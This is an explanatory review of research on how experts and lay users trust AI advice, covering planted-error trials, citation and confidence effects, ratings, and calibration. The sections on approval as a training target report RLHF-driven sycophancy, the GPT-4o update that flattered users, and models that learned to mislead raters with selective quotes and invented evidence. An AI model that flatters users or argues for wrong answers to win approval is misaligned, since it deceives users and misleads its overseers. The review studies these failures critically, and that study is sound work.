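Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare, which predicts a patient's risk from hospital records. It plots the risk over time, lists the factors behind it and adds a short interpretation by a language model. Sixteen clinicians, from medical students and nurses to chief physicians, each assessed ten patients, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same records. The researchers deliberately included patients for whom AICare's prediction was wrong.

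The clinicians' average on the 12-item trust scale was 5.18 out of 7, with a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) of 0.78. With AICare they reported less mental effort and more confidence in their assessments, but they were not measurably more accurate. More confidence without more accuracy can be a sign of over-trust, unless the clinicians had been underconfident before. However, the study had only 80 assessments in each condition, so it could easily have missed a ten-point change in accuracy.

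*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested how a confidence indicator affects trust. In the study, 28 radiologists, oncologists and other breast-cancer clinicians diagnosed ultrasound images with help from an image classifier. The classifier, a simpler kind of AI than a language model, was right 81% of the time. The clinicians saw ten images with the classifier's diagnosis alone, then thirty with a percentage for each possible diagnosis, and rated their trust out of 5 after every image. When the classifier's confidence was below 90%, trust was 0.16 points lower than when it showed no percentage. When confidence was 90% or more, trust was 0.10 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The abstract nonetheless says that high confidence "substantially increased trust".

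It also says that high confidence led to overreliance and lowered accuracy, but the figures look wrong. They show a statistically significant drop of 1.5 points for high confidence and a non-significant drop of 8.7 points for low confidence. The two estimates had nearly the same margin of error for every other outcome, so two of the numbers have probably been swapped, and it is unclear which kind of case had the 8.7-point drop. Some of the differences could also be due to the low-confidence images presumably being harder, or to practice or tiredness, because everyone saw the conditions in the same order.

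In a larger study of this type, 75 professionals in healthcare, finance, education and journalism judged 200 answers for accuracy, helpfulness and trust (Patel, 2025, *Multi-Modal Fact-Verification Framework for Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models*). Half the answers came straight from a language model, and the other half had passed through Patel's system, which checks claims against databases and the web, corrects errors, and adds confidence indicators and sources. Satisfaction was 89% with the checked answers and 64% with the unchecked ones.

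The professionals particularly valued the confidence indicators and sources. But the study can't show that these features caused any of the extra 25 points in satisfaction, because the system also changed the text of the answers. In Patel's benchmark tests, the system raised accuracy from 72% to 92%, so much of the extra satisfaction may have been warranted.

### How precise a score from 20 experts is

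Li, Li and colleagues (2024) built *Vital Insight*, a tool for researchers who study people's daily lives through phone and smartwatch data. It plots heart rate, steps and phone use, and a language model suggests what the person was doing. Twenty such researchers answered multiple-choice questions about someone's day, such as what the person was doing at 6:30 pm. After each question they answered with the AI's help, they rated their trust in the AI and its helpfulness from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.94 (SD 0.80) and helpfulness averaged 4.0.

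If each expert had given one rating, the uncertainty in the trust score would depend on the SD divided by the square root of the number of experts. For 20 people, a 95% interval extends 2.09 times that amount in each direction:

3.94 ± 2.09 × 0.80 / √20 = 3.94 ± 0.37

The interval runs from about 3.6 to 4.3. Each expert rated the AI after each of six questions, for a total of 120 ratings. Treating these ratings as independent would narrow the interval to between 3.8 and 4.1, but this would overstate the precision, because someone who trusts the AI on one question will tend to trust it on the next.

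Comparing two versions of a tool is harder. Suppose 20 experts used a version with a confidence label, 20 others used one without it, and their scores varied as much as these. The difference between the two averages would have a margin of error of about half a point, so the study would probably not detect a 0.3-point increase in trust caused by the label.

Small studies are also bad at ruling out harm. Suppose a developer shows each of 20 experts one wrong answer and they all reject it. The measured overreliance rate is zero, but the true rate could be as high as 14%, because at that rate there is still about a 5% chance (0.86²⁰) that all 20 would reject the answer. To lower that limit to 1%, the developer would need about 300 experts, all of whom reject the answer.

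### What goes into a trust rating

These calculations are valid only if the experts are a random sample and say what they think. Zhu and colleagues recruited clinicians through professional contacts, and each clinician worked one-on-one with a researcher. Twelve of the 20 experts who rated Vital Insight had also tested its first version, and the developers had changed the tool in response to the testers' comments. Experts in these situations may give generous ratings. A new tool may also impress people who have used it for an hour and not yet run into its failures.

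Experts' ratings of a whole tool can overstate how much they trust its AI, because the ratings also reflect the rest of the tool. When 13 experts tested the first version of Vital Insight, their average trust in the system was 4.09 out of 5. They gave 4.37 to the daily self-reports and 4.32 to the graphs, neither of which contained any AI inference. The three parts that the language model wrote scored between 3.69 and 3.91.

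In the later test, Li and colleagues had the same experts work with and without the language model, which shows its contribution more clearly. With the model, the experts were more satisfied and took about 15 seconds longer per task, but they did not answer significantly more questions correctly. The tool's usability score was 73 out of 100 with the model and 71 without it, so most of what they liked about using the tool did not depend on the model.

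A rating is also hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the AI was for the people who gave it. AICare used one model to predict death within a year in kidney patients (AUC 0.90) and another to predict premature birth in pregnant women (AUC 0.74). If trust depended on accuracy, the obstetricians should have trusted the tool less, but only three of the 16 clinicians were obstetricians, too few to tell whether they did.

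### Finding faults and unmet needs

Small samples work much better for finding faults. If a problem bothers 30% of users, there is a 99% chance that it will bother at least one of 13 testers (1 − 0.7¹³). A developer needs only one good complaint to start looking into it.

The 13 testers of Vital Insight noticed that many of the "anomalies" the language model flagged were just unusual moments in an ordinary day. Li and colleagues then ran the detection ten times on each day of a week's data and found that the flagged times often changed between runs. In the next version, they used fixed rules based on what the experts looked for to pick out events, and used the language model only to explain them. The testers also wanted to see the evidence behind each inference. One said, "I wanted to know where that info (from LLM) is coming from." The new version listed the data behind each explanation.

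Watching people work can also reveal over-trust that a rating would miss. One expert read a person's own report of going out for milk tea and groceries, then checked it against the AI's account. Li and colleagues describe this as a sign that experts had come to treat the AI as another source of information. They are right, but this is a bit worrying because the AI had access to the person's report, so its agreement may not have confirmed anything.

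### What happens when the advice is wrong

Researchers can measure overreliance in experts, as in the public, by planting errors in an AI's answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

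Three other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had received the errors. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% interval 8 to 20). That difference is averaged over all six cases, only three of which had errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three, they did so by an average of about 28 points.

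The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Some of the gap probably has another cause. In the three cases with planted errors, the comparison group could consult a correct recommendation, so it may have done better partly because that recommendation helped, not only because bad advice harmed the other group. A third group working without AI would have shown whether wrong advice was worse than none.

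*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by recording each physician's own answer first. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After answering each question, they saw the AI's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own. The researchers did not plant any of the AI's mistakes. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the tool was useful overall, although some of the gain could have come from thinking about the questions again.

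In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Physicians abandoned the right answer in 17 of these decisions (35%). They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the AI's answer, but in only two of the 25 where they thought none did.

Chanda and colleagues did not control which wrong answers had convincing citations, so the study does not establish that the citations misled the physicians. A physician who already finds a wrong answer plausible may be more likely to see support for it in a passage on the right disease. The numbers are also small, which makes the estimates imprecise. The share of physicians who kept their right answer despite a citation that seemed to support the wrong one was 35%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 53%.

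### Whether expertise protects against over-trust

Experts can check an AI's answers against their own knowledge, so expertise should help them judge those answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested this with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

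| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as inexperienced ones, but still got most of those mammograms wrong. Moderate experience helped very little. As in the Pakistani trial, the study compared right advice with wrong advice, so the drop in accuracy is partly due to losing good advice.

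All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training in AI in addition to their medical knowledge, and planted errors still lowered their scores. The training wasn't enough to prevent the problem, but it may still have helped. The trial couldn't test this because no untrained physicians took part.

Senior clinicians using AICare explored the data behind its predictions more than their junior colleagues did, for example by paging further down the list of risk factors. Zhu and colleagues think the senior clinicians were checking the AI because they wanted to challenge it. That may well be right, but the study did not show that exploring the data helped them catch more of the AI's errors.

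In the dermatology study, expertise seems to have protected physicians well only when the evidence for a wrong answer looked weak. Physicians who saw no support for the wrong answer in its citations kept their own right answer 92% of the time.

A confidence indicator may help in those harder cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. That group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other group (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

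The ratings were averaged across three language models from different families, so the traffic light was closer to a second opinion than to a chatbot's statement of its own confidence. Qazi and colleagues tested the light and the benchmark figure only together, so either could have produced most of the benefit. That benefit presumably depended on the light warning physicians about most of the planted errors, and a green light on a wrong answer might well have made things worse.

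### How to design a better small study

To test the effect of a confidence indicator, a developer should have experts use the tool with and without it, keeping everything else the same. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an AI system that answers questions about scientific papers. One version split each answer into separate claims, matched them to evidence in the papers and listed relevant claims that the answer had left out. People trusted the system less with this display than with a simpler interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly.

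The study should also include planted errors labelled "high confidence". Suppose 30 experts each judge 24 cases, and the AI is right in half of them. Among both the right and the wrong answers, a third are labelled "high confidence", a third are labelled "low confidence" and a third have no label. The experts then make 120 decisions about wrong answers labelled "high confidence" and 120 about wrong answers with no label. Showing each case with different labels to different experts keeps the hard cases from being concentrated under one label.

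Comparing those two sets would estimate the label's effect on overreliance to within about 13 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a rise from 50% to 75%, as in the earlier invented example, but not a rise of five points. The same comparison for the right answers would estimate the label's effect on underreliance.

Chanda and colleagues propose a similar approach for citations. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, and no passages. They could then compare how willing a physician is to accept the same wrong answer with a passage that only matches the topic and with no passage.

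Recording each expert's own answer first, as Chanda and colleagues did, might make the experts more careful than they would be at work, because they have already committed to an answer. Warnings can have the same effect. Zhu and colleagues told their clinicians beforehand that AICare could be wrong and that they needed to verify its output. This was responsible, but it may have lowered overreliance in the study.

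A panel of people who neither built nor used the tool should score accuracy without knowing which summaries the AI wrote. In *Vital Insight*, the first author checked the facts in summaries by the language model and by the experts, and marked 2% of the AI's facts and 11% of the experts' as wrong. A developer might recognise the AI's style and judge it more leniently. The AI's summaries were also vaguer, with about half as many facts for their length, and "came back home later in the evening" is harder to get wrong than "came back home around 7pm". The panel's rubric would need to give credit for such detail.

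## Satisfaction ratings and preferences of ordinary users

Companies can't send every chatbot answer to an expert panel, so they ask users, who read the answers anyway, to rate them instead. A satisfaction rating is a user's report of how pleased they were with an answer. Companies can collect many of these ratings cheaply, and they use them to compare models and train new ones. But people often ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they may be pleased with a wrong answer.

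### Thumbs, scores and votes

The simplest rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath the answer. It takes one click, but only some users use it, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked the facts or just the tone. Researchers more often ask for a score, usually out of five. People use such scales differently, and a score for a whole session combines good and bad answers, including bad ones the user never noticed.

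Side-by-side votes avoid the problem of differing scales. A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 such votes in the spring of 2025 through a public website with 11,650 users in 136 countries. The votes covered 13 AI models, nearly all of which could search the web. A vote shows only which answer the user preferred, and that answer can still be wrong.

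Researchers turn votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model the score that best explains its wins and losses:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model that leads by one point wins 73% of the time. Researchers can also add features of the answers, such as length, to see which are associated with winning.

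### Lay readers and poor medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether the public's ratings reflect accuracy. They took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer the public, and had the language model GPT-3 answer each one. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". Based on their combined judgments, 56% of the answers were high in accuracy and 44% were low.

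The researchers selected 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers, and recruited 300 people online for three experiments of 100 each. Each person read ten questions with one answer each. In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones, about the same as chance. Their average confidence was about 3.9 out of 5, whether they guessed right or wrong.

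In the second experiment, people rated the answers without knowing who wrote them. Ninety-six of the 100 passed the screening:

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
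| Would seek further medical attention (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

High-accuracy AI answers scored statistically significantly higher than the doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness. Low-accuracy AI answers also scored slightly higher than the doctors', but those differences could be due to chance. The public therefore rated the low-accuracy answers about as trustworthy as the doctors', and one of the paper's headings overstates this result by calling them "more trustworthy".

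The comparison between good and poor AI answers matters more for over-trust. Readers called 95% of the good answers valid, but also 87% of the poor ones. Treating "valid" and "not valid" as two levels of confidence gives an AUC of 0.54, barely above chance. Trust scores for good and poor answers also differed by only 0.2 points, while individual ratings typically varied by about a point.

The 87% is not quite an overreliance rate, because an answer counted as "low accuracy" even if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". Some readers may have been reasonable to accept such answers.

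The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers they were grading, and a follow-up test suggests that this affected their ratings. Three of the four later graded the doctors' answers, again knowing the source. They rated the AI answers significantly lower than the doctors' for accuracy, completeness and strength. Six other physicians graded the same answers without knowing who had written them, and found no significant difference on any of these measures.

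Shekar and colleagues conclude that experts are biased against answers they know to be from an AI. Different physicians did the two rounds of grading, so differences between the graders could explain part of the change, but bias is the more likely explanation. That bias may have led the four original physicians to mark down some decent answers, which would make the public look more gullible in the main result than it was.

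In the third experiment, the researchers told each person that all ten answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The labels were random and mostly made little difference, but high-accuracy AI answers earned more trust with the "doctor" label than with either of the others. The labels had no detectable effect on trust in low-accuracy answers. Shekar and colleagues infer that a trusted source and a good answer reinforce each other. They may be right, but a significant effect for one set of answers and not the other doesn't establish that the effects differ.

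GPT-3 is older than ChatGPT, so the 44% doesn't measure the accuracy of current systems. The study is still useful evidence about readers, who had little ability to tell good medical answers from poor ones by reading them. Better models make fewer errors, but there is no obvious reason the remaining errors would be easier for a lay reader to spot. But these readers were rating answers to strangers' questions, and someone with the symptoms might read more carefully or already know something about the condition.

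### A faster search with an error in it

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) let people search up to ten times per task, whereas people reading a single answer on a survey page can't ask a second question. The researchers recruited 90 Americans online in the spring of 2023 and randomly assigned them either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences and gave no links.

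Each person made five choices between two SUVs for a delivery business. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer. The AI tool was usually reliable on the first four choices. The fifth choice, which was the same for everyone, included a Toyota 4Runner. The tool tended to report that car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier vehicle look like it had less space.

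| | Ordinary search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right choice, first four tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice, fifth task | 93% | 47% |
| Overall experience (1–5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

People liked the AI tool much better, and the first four tasks justified their preference, since the tool halved their time with no measurable loss of accuracy. On the fifth task, more than half of them chose the wrong car.

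On the fifth task, 27 of the 51 people with the AI tool got wrong information, and all 27 made the wrong choice, an overreliance rate of 100%. None of them refined the question or checked a figure after receiving the wrong answer. The other 24 got correct information because of how they had asked, and all chose correctly. Most people who pasted the whole question into the tool got the wrong answer, while all 11 who made four or more queries got the right figures.

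Afterwards, both groups rated the results they had seen about equally reliable, mostly a 4 or 5 out of 5. A satisfaction score can reflect only the errors that users notice, and these users apparently noticed none. In a second experiment, highlighting doubtful numbers in red roughly doubled accuracy on the hard task, so people could check when something prompted them to.

Spatharioti and colleagues chose the fifth task because the tool got it wrong, so 47% is not an estimate of how often AI search misleads people. They also always placed it last, after four tasks on which the tool was mostly right, which may have made people more likely to accept the fifth answer. A tool that is usually right would have the same effect in real life.

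### Votes and the number of citations

Some people who thought the SUV tool less reliable complained that it gave no sources. AI search products now generally cite sources, and the votes in *Search Arena* show how users respond. Miroyan and colleagues added the difference in the number of cited sources to the Bradley–Terry model and found a coefficient of 0.209, which means that a one-unit lead on their normalised scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. Length had a larger effect, with a coefficient of 0.334, or a rise from 50% to 58%. For simple factual questions the effect of length was less than half as large, presumably because users want short answers to them.

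For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues then had a language model split each answer into claims, read the cited pages and classify each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. Users favored answers with supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) and answers with irrelevant ones (0.27) almost equally. Contradicting citations had no significant effect on their votes.

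Miroyan and colleagues conclude that "users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations". The votes are consistent with this, and few people would notice the difference without opening the links. Many of the irrelevant citations came close to supporting the claim, such as a page on a related subject or one from which the model had inferred slightly too much.

But the analysis is purely correlational, as the researchers stress. Answers with more citations may also contain more information, and users may have voted for the information. In that case, answers with more irrelevant citations would win more often even if users didn't care about citations. Votes also show which answer users prefer, not which they believe, and someone can prefer the answer with more links because it gives them more places to check.

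Answers that cited programming sites, blogs or social media also did slightly better in the votes, while those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and found sensible reasons for the Wikipedia result. Wikipedia articles are often too broad for a specific question, and they can lag behind the news. One losing answer cited Wikipedia for a question about sports news, while the winner cited a news outlet's sports pages.

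Another of their tests suggests that voters respond to content as well as to links. On a companion site for general chat, they compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, hiding the citations. Over 544 comparisons the two versions were about level. The search version won 143, the other won 156, and 245 were ties. On factual questions, though, users significantly preferred the search version. With the citations hidden, that preference must have come from the text, and Miroyan and colleagues point to its more precise names, dates and figures. A model that looks things up should get more of its figures right, though precise figures can still be wrong.

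### What users judge better than experts

Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the contests. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original voters 68% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, that is equivalent to a kappa of 0.36, about the same as the agreement between physicians in HealthBench. Some of the disagreement probably comes from careless voting, and some must come from experts having to guess what the user meant to ask.

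Users are also the best judges of whether they understood an answer. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, the doctors' and the AI's answers differed most in how well people understood them. One doctor's reply to a football player who asked how to tape his fingers is a misspelled run-on that is hard to follow. Accurate advice does little good if the patient can't understand it, so some of the public's preference for the AI answers was deserved.

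In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, Han and colleagues (2026) had ten parents of heart patients, none with medical training, and eight pediatric cardiologists rate the same set of AI-written summaries. GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries from notes on 50 children in a cardiac intensive care unit, describing each child's progress over two days in six to eight plain sentences. Two parents and two cardiologists read each summary alongside the original notes.

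On a four-point scale, parents gave the summaries between 3.25 and 3.36 on three questions about helpfulness. The cardiologists underestimated the families' reaction, giving 2.97 when asked how helpful a summary would be to a patient's family. Han and colleagues found some summaries that clinicians thought unhelpful and parents thought very helpful. A hospital that relied on the clinicians' ratings alone might have dropped a tool that families wanted.

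However, the difference is modest. Judging by the test statistic, a randomly chosen parent's rating would be higher than a randomly chosen cardiologist's about 61% of the time, counting ties as half. The test also overstates the significance (P = .007) because it treats 200 ratings from just 18 people as independent. The parents were reading about other people's children, and a frightened parent at their own child's bedside might want something different.

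The parents' scores did not measure accuracy. Han and colleagues report that parents rated only readability and helpfulness, yet they also write that physicians judged accuracy less favorably than parents did. The cardiologists scored the summaries 3.19 for accuracy, 3.04 for completeness and 2.96 for how little revision they needed. Parents could not know what was missing from a summary they found clear. Han and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of rating, which is sound advice as long as nobody averages them into a single score.

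### When approval becomes the training target

Developers also train models on ratings, so a flattering rating can do more harm than if it only appeared in a report. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect comparisons in which people choose the better of two replies, then train a second program, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce replies with higher predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

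This process can magnify a small bias in the ratings. For two possible replies to the same question, the ideal result of the training is:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / penalty strength)

Suppose a model goes along with a user's factual mistake 10% of the time and corrects it otherwise. Raters choose the agreeable reply in 55% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2 under the Bradley–Terry formula. With a penalty strength of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by exp(2), or about 7.4, so the model now goes along with the mistake 45% of the time. Real training only approximates this formula, but it shifts the model's behavior in the same direction.

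Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes Sharma and colleagues' analysis of preference data released by Anthropic. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, and people sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

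*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among those with high rewards. It proposes keeping the model as close as possible to the ordinary trained model without letting sycophancy rise above its level before RLHF. This requires developers to measure sycophancy.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

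OpenAI's tests before the launch gave little warning. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small share of users who were given the new version seemed to like it, based on a comparison of their ratings and behavior with those of other users. Some staff who tested the model by hand thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns and launched the update.

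OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25. By that Sunday it had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later called the decision to launch "the wrong call." In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. It has since committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to blocking a launch over problems such as hallucination or deception, even when user tests look good.

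This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it includes no figures on how much users liked the update or how much more sycophantic it was. OpenAI also changed several things at once and called its diagnosis early, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI still considers such data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. The episode is still good evidence that a model can please users in a trial while getting worse in ways that matter to them.

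Besides using flattery, a model could learn to win approval for a wrong answer by arguing for it better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happens in ordinary training. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

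| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward learned from public side-by-side votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, reward learned from people judging arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy hardly changed. The extra approval went largely to wrong answers, which the trained models supported with more consistent arguments, selectively quoted passages and more convincing invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy rose and wrong answers misled people far less often. The researchers took this as a sign that their code worked.

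The experiment has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found major bugs, including one that cut off part of the input. They argue that a model trained under these conditions could not learn to be correct, so it learned to be persuasive instead. They reran the case in the first row of the table with a newer model and a somewhat more realistic setup. The misleading behavior disappeared, though the model still learned little. When they also fixed the main bugs, the result reversed, and training appeared to make the model much more accurate.

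Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the other two cases, but they found that the code had also cut off about 35% of the programming prompts. According to a reader's comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen has defended the original setup as realistic, though the reader was not persuaded. The figures in the table are therefore weak evidence about how models behave after normal training. Chandna and colleagues do not question the general claim that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. How strongly models respond to that incentive probably depends on how easily they can earn approval by being right.

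## Checks of how accurate stated confidence and citations are

A reader who believes a "90% sure" label is over-trusting it if fewer than 90% of the answers with that label are right. Researchers can test this without users by asking a system questions with known answers and recording the confidence it states for each answer. They can check citations by reading the cited pages.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

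The simplest method is to ask the model for a confidence level, which works with any model and almost any question. The model generates a figure such as "85%" the same way it generates all its text, by predicting what should come next.

Developers can also use the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer. If a two-token answer has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the result is 0.72. Long answers get low values whether or not they are true, so researchers often adjust for length by taking the geometric mean, which is 0.85 here. The result still depends on wording as well as facts. A model might put all its probability on one date but split it between "4 July" and "July 4". Many companies also don't let outsiders see these probabilities.

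A third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight out of ten agree, the confidence is 80%. Generating ten answers takes ten times as much computation as generating one, and a model that learned a falsehood in training may repeat it every time.

Tools that search the web can instead base confidence on the quality of the pages they find, for example by scoring an answer drawn from a government site higher than one drawn from a forum.

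These methods can give very different figures for the same answer, so a bare "high confidence" label is hard to interpret. Developers seldom publish the figures needed to check such a label. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the technical reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. The reports included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration results.

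### A worked calibration table

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it judged it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and it gave a probability for each. The researchers removed 13 problems that were already solved or had faulty wording, and the model worked on the other 87 for about three weeks. It solved nine, which is impressive but far fewer than it had forecast.

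| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Share solved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% | 56.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% | 54.8 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% | 45.0 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% | 90.0 |

The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of problems in each row:

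(42 × 47.7 + 19 × 56.8 + 17 × 54.8 + 8 × 45.0 + 1 × 90.0) / 87 = 51.3 points, or 0.513

The model was overconfident in every row. Its average forecast was 61.7%, and it solved 10.3% of the problems.

The forecasts were still somewhat useful for choosing problems. The model solved 24% of the problems it rated at 75% or higher and 7% of the rest, and its forecasts had an AUC of 0.71. With only nine successes, though, the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

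These were forecasts about problems the model had not yet tried, and forecasting is harder than judging a finished answer. The model also chose the problems itself, and choosing those it rated highly tends to favor those it overrated. The 51-point gap therefore doesn't show how overconfident the same model would be about a factual question.

### Stated confidence on more ordinary questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, recording their plan before running it. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. Weighting the published results for each set by its number of questions lowers these figures to 81% and 72%, but the gap is still 9 points.

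That average conceals large differences between tasks. The table shows the averages across the 11 models:

| Task | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 82% | 94% |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 91% | 96% |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| Predicting a person's age at death | 61% | 53% |
| Judging supplied answers, of which 52% were true | 69% | 52% |
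| Logic puzzles from the LSAT, a US law school exam | 84% | 59% |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and most overconfident on the logic puzzles. Psychologists call this pattern the hard–easy effect and have long observed it in people. It arises when confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder.

The six sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed the age-at-death task to vary difficulty alone. A model received a person's sex and current age, guessed their age at death, and gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real probability from official US life tables. On average, the models gave a 34% probability of being within one year, but the real probability was 10%. They gave an 81% probability of being within 20 years, and the real probability was 92%.

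Five of the 11 were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. On the age-at-death task, their confidence and accuracy both averaged 54%. The other six, called chat models, averaged 67% confidence and 53% accuracy. The correlation between confidence and the real probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

Memory may explain some of that advantage, but probably not all of it. Three of the five reasoning models appeared to use specific figures from the life tables in at least half of their answers. The other two, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, almost never did, but their calibration errors of 0.04 and 0.06 were lower than any chat model's.

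Reasoning models' stated confidence was less reliable on other tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the supplied answers an average 96% probability of being true, although barely half were. OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on the SAT questions, with 76% confidence and 98% accuracy.

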